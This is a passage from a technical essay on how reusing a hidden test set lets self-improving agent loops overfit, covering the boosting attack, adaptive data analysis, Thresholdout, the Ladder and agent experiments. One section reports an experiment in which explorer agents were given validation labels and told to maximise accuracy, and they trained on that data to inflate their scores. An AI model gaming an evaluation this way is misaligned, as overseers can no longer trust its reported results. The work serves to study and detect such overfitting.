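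These percentages are not values of π, however. Ji and Ding counted an edit as helpful if its measured score was higher than the current baseline's, which includes lucky edits, and they counted crashes and timeouts as failures. The true share of useful edits may therefore have been lower and may have fallen faster. Suppose that useful edits passed 95% of the time and all others passed 30% of the time, because many of them crashed or did harm. Pass rates of 70% and 43% would then mean that the useful share fell from 62% to 20%, and that the false share of accepted edits rose from 16% to 56%. The 95% and 30% are invented, but they show how a moderate fall in the pass rate can accompany a much larger fall in reliability. The later iterations may also have differed in other ways, such as how much room for improvement was left.

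One response is to screen proposals before testing them, which raises the share of tested proposals that are useful without using the hidden set. Ji and Ding had language models compare pairs of proposed edits before either was run. Without any record of earlier attempts, the models chose correctly in 82.8% of the pairs they decided early in a run, but in only 56.9% once three or more successful edits had accumulated. When the models also saw how similar earlier edits had turned out, their accuracy on the late pairs was 83.5%. In live tests on a small language model, a loop with such screening improved its score by 10.7% over 100 training runs, against 7.1% for the ordinary loop. Both figures are the best of many measured scores, so both probably include some selection bias.

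Using a larger hidden set doesn't necessarily prevent false promotions. Sun and colleagues ran a loop that proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning pipeline in each of 200 rounds and promoted the best one if it showed any gain. They checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 hidden examples, the loop made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, or about 19% of all its promotions. With 10,000, it made 71, or about 17%. A gate that accepts any gain will pass a useless candidate about half the time, however large the set is. A larger set mostly limits how harmful a change can be and still pass.

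### The boosting attack

The calculations so far treat each candidate's luck as separate, but luck can also accumulate when a loop reuses a hidden set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden labels, each 0 or 1 at random. No method can predict such labels better than chance. A slightly strengthened version of the attack goes as follows:

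1. Write 100 lists of 1,000 random guesses.
2. Submit each list and receive one bit of feedback, which is whether more than half of its guesses were right.
3. If more than half were right, keep the list. Otherwise, flip every guess in it, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.
4. For each label, take the majority vote of the 100 lists.

A random list gets about 500 labels right, with a standard deviation of about 16, and typically lands about 13 above or below 500. If it gets 487 right, flipping it gives 513. After step 3, the average list is therefore right about 51.3% of the time, which is hardly useful by itself. But each label gets about 51.3 correct votes out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie, so the majority vote is right for about 60% of the labels.

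On 1,000 new labels, the same vote would score about 50%, because the feedback carried no information about them. The vote was fitted only to the hidden set, and this took just 100 bits of feedback, none of which revealed any particular label.

This error is much larger than selection alone would cause. The best of 100 lists would score about 54%. With 1,000 lists, the best would score about 55% and the majority vote about 79%.

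The original attack discards the below-average lists instead of flipping them, so it is a little weaker and would reach about 57% in this example. Blum and Hardt simulated it with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The combined submission's leaderboard score kept rising, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attack still works if the feedback is off by up to 1/√n for n labels, or about three points in the example.

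The attack depends on reusing the same labels. If each list were scored against a new set, its bit of feedback would apply only to labels that were never used again, and the vote would score 50% on every set.

A proposer can overfit to a hidden set without seeing its questions. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out that attacks which guess each item's label separately are easy to carry out without access to the test items. For example, a proposer could write code that uses the wording of any yes-or-no question to produce an arbitrary but repeatable answer. The gate would run this code on the hidden questions and report whether it passed. The proposer could then combine many such programs by majority vote.

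### How an agent can do this by accident

A well-meaning proposer wouldn't submit random guesses, but many of a harness's settings, such as the order of its instructions or the number of times it retries a failed command, make little difference on average. Changing one of them may still alter the results on a few tasks.

Suppose the hidden set has 200 tasks and the proposer tries an edit that has no effect on population performance. The edit changes the results on eight hidden tasks, each equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The gate keeps the edit if there are more gains than losses and otherwise discards it, so each such edit adds about one task to the hidden score on average. The next edit starts from code that includes those gains, so ten such edits would raise the hidden score by 4 or 5 points, with no improvement on new tasks. The edits play the same role as the random lists, and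 the final harness that of the majority vote.

Unlike in the record-setting model, where each candidate's luck is drawn afresh, each candidate here inherits the lucky matches of its ancestors. If the gate used new tasks in every round, it could still promote a useless edit, but the edit's apparent gain would vanish in the next round. The effect is also weaker when the agent's results vary between runs, because some of the lucky gains won't repeat.

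A proposer that reads past results can speed up overfitting to the hidden set. If the gate has promoted two edits that lengthened a prompt, the proposer may reasonably try lengthening it again. But if those promotions were due to chance, the third edit follows a pattern that exists only in the hidden set. More detailed feedback gives the proposer more such patterns to follow.

Human analysts can make the same mistake in good faith. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of Freedman's paradox. An analyst uses the data to choose which variables look promising, then fits a model with only those variables and runs a standard significance test on the same data. The test can show a strong relationship even when every variable is noise, because it doesn't account for how the analyst chose the variables.

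The accidental version is probably much weaker than the deliberate attack. The attack sets its guess for every label separately, whereas a harness edit usually applies one general rule to many tasks. The attack also works best with only two possible answers, because Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of submissions needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also attacked the ImageNet benchmark, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories. Their best attack used an existing model to narrow down the likely categories for each image, but gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 submissions. They consider attacks this sophisticated unlikely to arise from a well-intentioned researcher's ordinary work.

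However, agent benchmarks are much smaller than ImageNet. In the two-answer attack, the bias depends on the ratio of submissions to hidden items. The ImageNet attack made one submission for every 10 images, while a loop that tests 100 candidates on 200 hidden tasks makes one for every two tasks.

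## How often can one hidden set be used before its scores mislead?

The number of reliable uses depends on how much the proposer learns from each one. With 10,000 hidden items, statistical theory can guarantee, at 95% confidence, that scores are accurate to within 5 points over about 2,500 proposals. This requires that the proposer learn only which proposals won, and that no more than seven win. If the proposer sees every exact score, the same reasoning covers only the first six agents. Both figures hold even for a proposer that is trying to exploit the hidden set, so scores in an ordinary loop may stay accurate for much longer. The figures come from adaptive data analysis, the study of how to draw valid conclusions from data when earlier answers influence later questions.

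### One test, or a list fixed in advance

Suppose someone tests one finished agent once on n hidden items, each scored between 0 and 1. Let J be the agent's population performance and Ĵ its average hidden score. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

Pr(|Ĵ − J| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, gives

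ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 items and δ = 5%, the error is at most 4.3 points. Four times as many items would halve this bound. At a pass rate of 70%, the usual normal approximation gives 2.8 points, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. If tasks from the same codebase tend to succeed or fail together, 200 tasks from ten codebases give a less precise estimate than 200 independent tasks would.

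Now suppose that k agents exist before anyone looks at the hidden set. Each has at most a 2 exp(−2nε²) chance of a misleading score, and the chance that at least one of them does is no more than the sum of these chances. This step is called the union bound, and it gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 items, the error bound is 6.4 points for 100 agents and 9.4 points for a million. It grows slowly because k, the number of agents, is inside a logarithm. The bound covers all the agents at once, including the top scorer, so it already allows for luck in the top score.

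### When results shape the next candidate

The union bound requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the hidden set. Adaptive dependence violates this requirement because a different hidden set could have led to different candidates.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, deal with this by listing every candidate that the proposer might have written. The first candidate is the root of a tree. On n pass/fail items, its score can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead to a different second candidate. By round k there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible candidates, a count that *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) also uses. The tree depends on how the proposer would react to each score, but not on the scores that actually occur. The union bound therefore works again, with the whole tree as the list, and the error is at most of order

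√(k log(n + 1) / n).

The number of candidates is now outside the logarithm. With 1,000 items and 100 candidates, the bound is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful. The guarantee becomes meaningless as the number of candidates, k, approaches the number of items, n.

A better proof wouldn't help much, because the boosting attack does produce errors of order √(k/n). If the answers are precise enough, two queries can produce a misleading score. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes a first query whose average encodes the entire hidden set in its last digits. The second query equals 1 on those items and 0 on everything else, so it averages 100% on the hidden set but close to zero on the population. Pass rates don't have enough digits for this, but a detailed log of the hidden tasks could reveal just as much.

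The safe alternative is to give each candidate its own share of the hidden items. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that, in the worst case, reporting exact averages on reused data gives no better guarantee than splitting the data this way. With 100 candidates and 1,000 items, each share would have only 10 items.

Writing candidates in batches can also help. If a proposer writes 100 candidates in ten batches and sees results only between batches, there are ten rounds of adaptivity. Smith describes a method whose error is of order √(r log k / n) for r rounds. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) adds that anyone who knows the number of rounds can compute a concrete error bound for an analysis. But batching alone isn't enough if the gate returns exact averages, because the boosting attack needs only two rounds.

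### Thresholdout

Another approach is to add noise to the answers. The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one item and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε and δ are small privacy parameters, not the error and risk above. Replacing one hidden item with a fresh one would then barely change what the proposer learns or writes next, so a candidate can't be much better suited to the hidden items than to fresh ones. This guarantee holds whatever the proposer does with the answers.

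Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this idea in a method called Thresholdout. It compares scores on a hidden set with scores on a training set, which in an agent loop would be the development set. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise.
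3. If the gap is smaller, return the development score. The proposer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, return the hidden score plus noise. Then draw new noise for the threshold and subtract one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose a candidate scores 72% on the development set and 70% on the hidden set. Thresholdout will probably return 72%. If the next candidate scores 80% and 69%, it will return a score close to 69% and use one unit of the budget.

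The guarantee covers up to m queries. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population value until B queries have had development scores that are off by more than τ/2. The number of hidden items must be of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the hidden set's size, n, because it appears only inside logarithms. The number of overfitted queries can grow almost as fast as n².

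The theorem's constants are very large, though. It requires about 55 million hidden items for 100 queries, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence. Giving each of 100 candidates its own fresh set would take about 166,000 items in total. With these constants, Thresholdout needs less data than fresh sets only beyond roughly 30,000 queries.

Thresholdout can work with far less data than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues tested it on random labels, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 hidden examples and 10,000 meaningless variables. They selected the 500 variables that looked most promising on both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points, which was the threshold. In a second test, 20 of the variables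 carried information about the label, and the procedure still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout isn't well suited to a gate meant to detect small gains. The seven promotions in the main AIDE² run averaged about one point each. With a threshold of 4 points, a gate using Thresholdout would often compare development scores, which the proposer can raise by fitting the development tasks.

### The Ladder

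A competition or a self-improving loop needs an accurate score only for the best candidate so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed margin η, only if a submission beats the last published score by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points and a published score of 60%, a submission that scores 61.5% leaves the published score unchanged, and one that scores 64.3% raises it to 64%.

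Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the leaderboard error. If A₁, A₂, … are the submissions and R_t is the published score after round t, it is

max over t of |(max over i ≤ t of J(A_i)) − R_t|,

the largest gap at any time between the published score and the true performance of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this error is at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

with high probability, for any k submissions by any strategy.

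The proof again relies on counting possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each update raises the published score by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η updates, however long the competition lasts. A list of the rounds with updates and the new scores fully describes a history, so for a fixed η the number of histories grows as a power of k. If the gate instead returns every exact score, each extra round multiplies the number of histories by n + 1.

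A smaller margin makes the published score more precise but allows more updates. The cube root comes from balancing these two effects. With 10,000 items and 100 submissions, the best margin is about 5 points, and the error bound at 95% confidence is about 15 points. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed for a list of submissions fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below order √(log k / n), even when submissions don't depend on earlier scores.

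Adding noise to both the comparisons and the published scores narrows this gap somewhat. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) uses this method to reduce the error to about n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt also describes an attack that badly biases the original Ladder but not the noisy version.

The margin can vary between submissions. For real competitions, Blum and Hardt recommend a version in which a submission must beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between the two sets of results. When they used this version to replay 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, the rankings hardly changed.

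### Counting histories under one-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restrict feedback further than the Ladder does, to one bit, so the proposer learns only whether its candidate beat the incumbent. Before the run, the designer sets a maximum number of candidates, T, and a maximum number of improvements. The loop stops when it reaches either limit.

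The derivation starts by fixing everything that doesn't depend on the hidden set, including the training data and the proposer's random seeds. The bits the proposer receives then completely determine its behaviour. In principle, one could feed it any sequence of wins and losses and write down the resulting agent without looking at a hidden item. Each possible sequence therefore corresponds to one fixed agent, and the union bound applies to the list of those agents.

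The next step is to count the histories. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is no incumbent to beat. By the time of the jth improvement, the other j − 1 could have occurred at any of the remaining T − 1 positions. There are therefore at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

histories, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the N_j agents and adding up the risks gives

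ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n)),

where δ_j is the share of the total risk assigned to the jth incumbent.

Suppose a loop scores a baseline agent and then makes seven promotions in 99 proposals. The final agent is the eighth improvement among 100 candidates, so the number of possible histories is

C(99, 7) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰.

Specifying one run with exactly seven promotions takes about 34 bits. If the whole 5% risk of error is assigned to the final agent, its hidden score is within 11.6 points of its population performance with 1,000 items, and within 3.7 points with 10,000. Including runs with fewer than seven promotions raises the 1,000-item margin only to 11.7 points.

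The table shows how the bound changes with the feedback. All the figures are for pass/fail items and 95% confidence.

| What the proposer learns | Possible agents | Error with 1,000 items | Error with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one agent tested once | 1 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Nothing, 100 agents fixed in advance | 100 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| One bit for each of 99 proposals, seven promotions | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 11.6 points | 3.7 points |
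| One bit for each of 99 proposals, any number of promotions | 2⁹⁹ | 19.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 99 exact scores before the last candidate | (n + 1)⁹⁹ | 59 points | 21 points |

Dwork and colleagues used this argument earlier for a method called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden set and limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. Long runs of "no" reveal little because there are few ways to arrange a handful of "yes" answers among them.

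Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter version for pass/fail items that accounts for how close the score is to 0% or 100%. At a pass rate of about 94% on 5,000 items, it reduces one of their bounds from 4.7 points to at most 2.5.

The bound limits the error in an incumbent's score, but doesn't show that each promotion was a real improvement. It can show that the run made progress overall if the intervals for the baseline and the final agent don't overlap. In the example with 10,000 items, splitting the 5% risk equally between the two agents limits the error to 1.5 points for the baseline and 3.7 for the final agent, so a measured gain of more than 5.2 points would be enough. With 1,000 items, the gain would have to be about 16.5 points.

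### When the one-bit bound fails

If the gate also returns scores, the count of histories is far too low. An exact score on 1,000 pass/fail items has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits. Ninety-nine such scores contain up to 987 bits, compared with 34 for the pattern of seven promotions. Logs and traces are worse because they can contain the text of hidden tasks, and the number of different traces a run could return has no useful limit. The final score may still be accurate, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

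The example has the same numbers of proposals and promotions as the main AIDE² run, but the bound doesn't apply to that run because its proposer read the grades of earlier agents.

Information can also leak if a proposer can see how long an evaluation took, what it cost or which error stopped it, because each reply then carries more than one bit. The language model may also have seen the hidden items during its training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using data collected after the model's training ended. They also warn against choosing the limits after seeing the results. Someone who observes seven promotions and then sets the limit at seven has not accounted for the histories that would have led to a different limit.

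### A limit on every method

Better methods can make a hidden set last longer, but not indefinitely. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method with n hidden items can stay accurate for every sequence of slightly more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n². It can't be lowered much further, because known methods that add noise to their answers can efficiently handle about n² queries. For 1,000 items, n² is a million, although the theorems leave out constant factors.

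The proof uses an analyst who knows the population but not which items are in the hidden set. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst asks about n² questions, designed like the hidden watermarks that identify who leaked a film. Accurate answers reveal one hidden item. The analyst then asks new questions that leave this item out, recovers another, and continues until only a few are unknown. The method then has so few items left to base an answer on that the analyst can easily find a question it gets wrong.

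The result assumes that the method runs in reasonable (polynomial) time and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as does most of cryptography. The analyst uses such functions to encrypt the questions, so that the method can't learn anything from them about the rest of the population. The items must also be complex enough that the hidden set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If each item has about n² binary features, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

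The Ladder avoids this limit because it isn't designed to answer every query. It can repeat an old score for thousands of submissions and still meet its own standard of accuracy.

### Why an ordinary agent may do better

The theory can't rule out an error as large as the worst-case bound of 59 points, but that doesn't make one likely. A proposer would need something like the boosting attack to get close to that bound, and ordinary harness edits resemble that attack only weakly.

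The candidates are also usually similar to one another. When they give nearly the same results on most items, many branches of the tree contain almost interchangeable agents, and counting them separately exaggerates the risk. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* shows that strong enough similarity roughly squares the number of queries a set can support at a given error.

Repeated testing has also done less damage than the theory allows because people often ignore small differences between scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who only checks whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best is, in effect, unknowingly running the Ladder. Hardt and Recht think this habit and the similarity of models explain part of the limited damage, but not all of it. The habit offers less protection in a loop that promotes any model with a higher score and shows the proposer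 every grade.

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are also simple to describe. A short message such as "use this architecture, this optimiser and a larger batch" leaves little room for details about particular hidden items. If a fresh agent builds a model from a message of at most B tokens (words or word pieces) and the training data, with a vocabulary of V possible tokens, the error in that model's hidden score is at most

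√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 10,000 hidden items, this is still about 13 points. The formula treats every string of tokens as equally plausible, including nonsense, so it greatly overstates how much a sensible message could reveal. The formula also applies only to the rebuilt model, although if that model does as well as the original, this suggests the original didn't depend on details of the hidden set.

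## How much does repeated selection mislead in practice?

Repeated selection has usually misled people far less than worst-case theory allows. Researchers have published hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, and Feldman and colleagues think tuning has probably added thousands more evaluations. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures. According to Bertran and colleagues, who review this work, models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost much of their lead, because researchers developed them with the most knowledge of earlier scores. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of over 100 Kaggle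 competitions, which entrants could see while they worked, with the final rankings on separate data. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Repeated selection misleads less than it could in the worst case, possibly because competing models are similar, some benchmarks have many possible answers, and good strategies are simple. People also lean on recent results or stay close to their first idea, so they don't exploit a test set as fully as a worst-case analyst would. Automated search has a slightly worse record. In 2025, Lennart Schneider and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of hyperparameter searches, in which a program tries many settings for a learning method. Bertran and colleagues report that overfitting to the validation data was common but usually mild, though occasionally bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

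### Agents that score their own solutions

The problem at first seemed much bigger for research agents. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-Bench, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. Each agent scored its own solutions, normally by five-fold cross-validation. It split the training data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. It then submitted the solution with the highest average score. The researchers graded the submission on hidden test data and recorded whether it would have won a medal.

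"AI Research Agents for Machine Learning: Search, Exploration, and Generalization in MLE-bench" tested agents on Kaggle competitions, where they normally chose their final solutions by validation score. When the researchers chose each agent's final solution by its test score instead, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. By comparison, their best new agent beat the previous record by about 8 points, 47.7% against 39.6%. The researchers took the gap between the two selection methods as evidence of systematic overfitting.

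They also let the test score guide the whole search, to find out where the damage occurred. This raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to weaker solutions, and by 12.4 points for an evolutionary agent. Using the test score only for the final choice produced the full gain for both agents, so their searches had found better solutions that they failed to submit. Two greedy agents, which always build on their highest-scoring solution, gained 15 and 16.6 points. Changing only the final choice recovered more than 60% of that. They lost the rest, up to about 6 points, because misleading scores had sent the search in the wrong direction. A keep-or-revert loop is also greedy, so it can lose points in both ways.

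However, the gap of 9 to 13 points overstates the problem, because choosing by test score has its own selection bias. Suppose three solutions are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance of winning a medal on the test data. Choosing without the test scores wins a medal half the time, while choosing by test score wins one 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of the time. Real solutions to the same competition have correlated scores, so the effect is smaller in practice, but there would be some gap even if no agent had overfitted. The same bias affects the finding that taking the best test score among the three solutions with the highest validation scores added about 10 points.

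Toledo and colleagues got more worrying results when they extended the search to 90 hours, with ten attempts per competition. The tree-search agent got worse after about 50 hours. A greedy agent with the same improved prompts and memory peaked at a medal rate of about 53% and then also declined. Validation scores kept rising throughout. Nobody chose these submissions by test score, so selection bias on the test set can't explain the decline.

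Ordinary luck can't easily explain it either. If every solution's score has the same amount of normally distributed random error, the top scorer from a larger pool has a more inflated score than the top scorer from a smaller one, but is on average at least as good. For quality to fall, some scores must be much less reliable than others, or the later solutions must be fitted to the validation data.

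A few unreliable scores can badly mislead selection. If 1% of solutions have a scoring bug that produces a perfect result, the chance that at least one has appeared is 18% after 20 solutions and 63% after 100. Once one appears, no correctly scored solution can beat it. This happened to an agent in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its code compared text labels with numbers, and the software library reported zero error whatever the predictions were.

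### AIRA₂: taking the scoring away from the agent

In March 2026, researchers at Meta presented AIRA₂, an agent whose evaluation protocol addresses this problem. Before a run, they divide a competition's training data into three fixed parts. The agent trains on 80% of the data. An outside program scores every solution on another 10%, the search split, whose labels the agent can't see. At the end, the program chooses the final solution by its score on the last 10%, the selection split, which isn't used during the search. The researchers then measure the result on the competition's own test set.

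The agent compares the scores of earlier solutions in its notes, so it learns from the search scores. The search split is therefore a development set with hidden labels. The system uses the hidden selection split only to make the final choice. The protocol leaves the agent with a fifth less training data.

The developers tested AIRA₂ with and without this protocol on 30 Kaggle competitions, using eight GPUs for up to 72 hours. Without the protocol, the agents wrote their own validation code and reported their own scores, as in the earlier study. The table gives the average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants that a solution beats. The standard errors are 3.4 to 4.3 points.

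| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed splits, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent's own scoring | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The developers estimate a slightly smaller benefit from the protocol, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Those figures come from a plot of performance over time and may compare runs in which the search split was also used to make the final choice. The benefit is large by either estimate.

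The agents' performance kept rising between 24 and 72 hours with the protocol but stopped improving without it. The developers describe a peak followed by a decline, but the difference between 56.8 and 56.3 is far too small to show that performance declined.

Most of the benefit also had little to do with long runs, because the agents with outside scoring were already 16.5 points ahead after three hours. Speed may be part of the reason, since five-fold cross-validation requires five training runs per solution and scoring on a fixed split requires only one, which lets an agent try more ideas in the same time. The lead widened from 15.0 to 19.7 points after the first day, and only this part of the benefit is clearly related to long runs.

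The developers then checked whether the agent had overfitted to the search split. Choosing the final solution by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the unseen selection split, and test performance rose throughout the run either way. They concluded that noisy, inconsistent evaluation had caused the earlier decline, rather than memorisation of the validation data.

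The check is good evidence that AIRA₂ didn't overfit badly to a fixed set with hidden labels. It is weaker evidence about the earlier agents, which could read their validation labels because these were part of the training data, and could have tuned their solutions to them. The new protocol hid the labels, fixed the split and moved scoring outside the agent, all at once. To separate noise from overfitting, the developers would need to test another version with fixed splits and outside scoring but visible labels. The distinction matters less to someone designing a gate, since the same protocol addresses both causes.

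Even a well-chosen solution can have an inflated score. If 20 solutions all benefit equally from overfitting to the search split, the best one still ranks first, but all 20 scores are too high. The selection split gives a better estimate, though it also has selection bias.

### Can another agent rebuild the result from 32 tokens?

Bertran and colleagues tested their theory that successful strategies are simple to describe. An explorer, an agent running on Claude Opus, edited training code, trained models and received their validation scores, but couldn't open the validation data. It worked on eight datasets covering tables, images, text, image generation and models of human preferences. The researchers also scored its models on an audit set and never gave it the results.

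Validation and audit scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, over up to several hundred iterations per task. This is the most direct evidence that an agent can see many exact scores without overfitting much.

The researchers then tested how much information the strategies contained:

1. Each time the explorer reached a new best validation score, a second agent read its logs and wrote a summary of at most 32 tokens.
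2. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. It couldn't see the explorer's code or any validation results.
3. The reproducer trained a model from the summary, and the researchers compared its validation score with the explorer's.

The summaries are dense. One for a language model begins "12L 768 6h128", which gives the number of layers and other dimensions of the network. The reproducer succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the three failures were all on image-classification tasks. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens didn't change the number of successes.

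In a separate test on one language model with about 30 non-default settings, the reproducers matched the explorer when given a 16-token summary. With 8 tokens they did much worse, because the summary no longer had room for settings such as the batch size. The reproducers therefore needed the information in the summary and couldn't simply recall a winning recipe from their training.

The success criterion was lenient, though. A reproducer passed if its result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, that allows a loss of 4.7 points, several times the size of a typical AIDE² promotion. On two of the datasets, the reproducer may not have needed a summary. With an empty summary, it reached 79.2% on a census-income task and 91.1% on a film-review sentiment task. The best models from the one-bit runs described below reached 81.9% and 94.3%,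 so the reproducer would have passed against them with an empty summary. These two datasets accounted for eight of the 38 successes.

A synthetic gene-expression task is more informative. An empty summary gave 61.8% accuracy on this task, against about 75% for the best one-bit model, and the reproducers with real summaries passed at all four checkpoints. Overall, the experiment shows that a few words can convey the main ideas behind the models, but not that they can convey what produces the last point or two of accuracy, which is where mild overfitting would be.

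### Do agents need exact scores?

Bertran and colleagues also ran the explorer with one-bit feedback. They ran it three times per dataset and limited each run to 50 models and seven improvements. On the audit data for all eight datasets, these explorers did as well as or slightly better than those that received full scores.

This is useful for designing gates, because one-bit feedback permits much tighter statistical guarantees and seems to reduce performance only slightly. The reduction may be small because the explorers mostly chose between quite different approaches, whose effects were large enough for a win or loss to be informative. An agent fine-tuning a nearly finished system might need the exact scores more.

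The guarantees held in practice. On the five classification tasks, the error bounds ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and audit scores differed by at most 1.9 points. The bounds were tight enough to show that the final models had truly improved on earlier ones.

Even so, a gap of 1.9 points may not be pure chance. The smallest of these tasks had 5,000 validation images and 5,000 audit images, so for a final model with about 94% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about half a point. The larger datasets give similar or smaller standard errors. If the largest gap belongs to a final model, it is at least about four standard errors, which suggests that some mild overfitting occurred even with one-bit feedback.

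### When the agent can open the validation data

Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting to see what it looks like when it is serious. They told the explorer that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation accuracy and gave it the validation examples with their labels. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which reward memorisation. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and corrupted 10% of the labels.

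The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, and others mixed it into the training set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was better than the audit result by more than 10% in relative terms.

The reproducers, which now received up to 128 tokens but still no validation data, couldn't match these inflated results. The researchers flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

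The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a checkpoint counted as overfitted only if its validation result was more than 10% better than its audit result. Any reproducer that roughly matched the audit result would therefore fall short of the validation result by more than the 5% needed to raise a flag. The test would probably miss an agent that had overfitted by one or two points, but it can detect blatant cheating and needs no new data.

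The explorer in this experiment had the answers, so it didn't have to infer anything from its scores. That is also a different failure from the gradual leak of information through a gate's decisions. Together with the main experiments, this experiment suggests that access to the data matters far more than repeated scoring, at least on sets of this size.

### Smaller hidden sets

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from large sets. In the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues, validation sets held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or five million tokens for the language model. Gates for agents often use 200 tasks or fewer. If the error from reuse followed the worst-case square-root rule, a barely noticeable error of half a point on 5,000 items would become 2.5 points on 200 items with the same number of candidates. That is larger than most of the promotions in AIDE².

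A harness may also be harder to summarise than a training recipe. The final AIDE² agent combines many rules and thresholds, and nobody has shown that a fresh agent could rebuild its performance from a 32-token summary. If a fresh agent failed, the harness might be fitted to details of the hidden tasks, or it might just be complicated.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Each agent had 100 steps per task and saw only validation scores, while the benchmark software withheld the test data. One of the agents, Karpathy's keep-or-revert loop autoresearch, had an average gain of 0.192 on the test data, where 1 is the full range of the metric. Its validation and test gains differed by 0.033 on average.

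This gap ignores direction, so it counts cases where the test result was better than the validation result as well as cases where it was worse. The average net overfitting therefore can't exceed it. For autoresearch, overfitting inflated the validation gain by at most 0.033 on average, about a sixth of the test gain. Across the six agents, the average gap ranged from 0.025 to 0.045 and the average test gain from 0.132 to 0.193. The measure treats any result below the baseline as zero gain, so it can hide cases where an agent made things worse.

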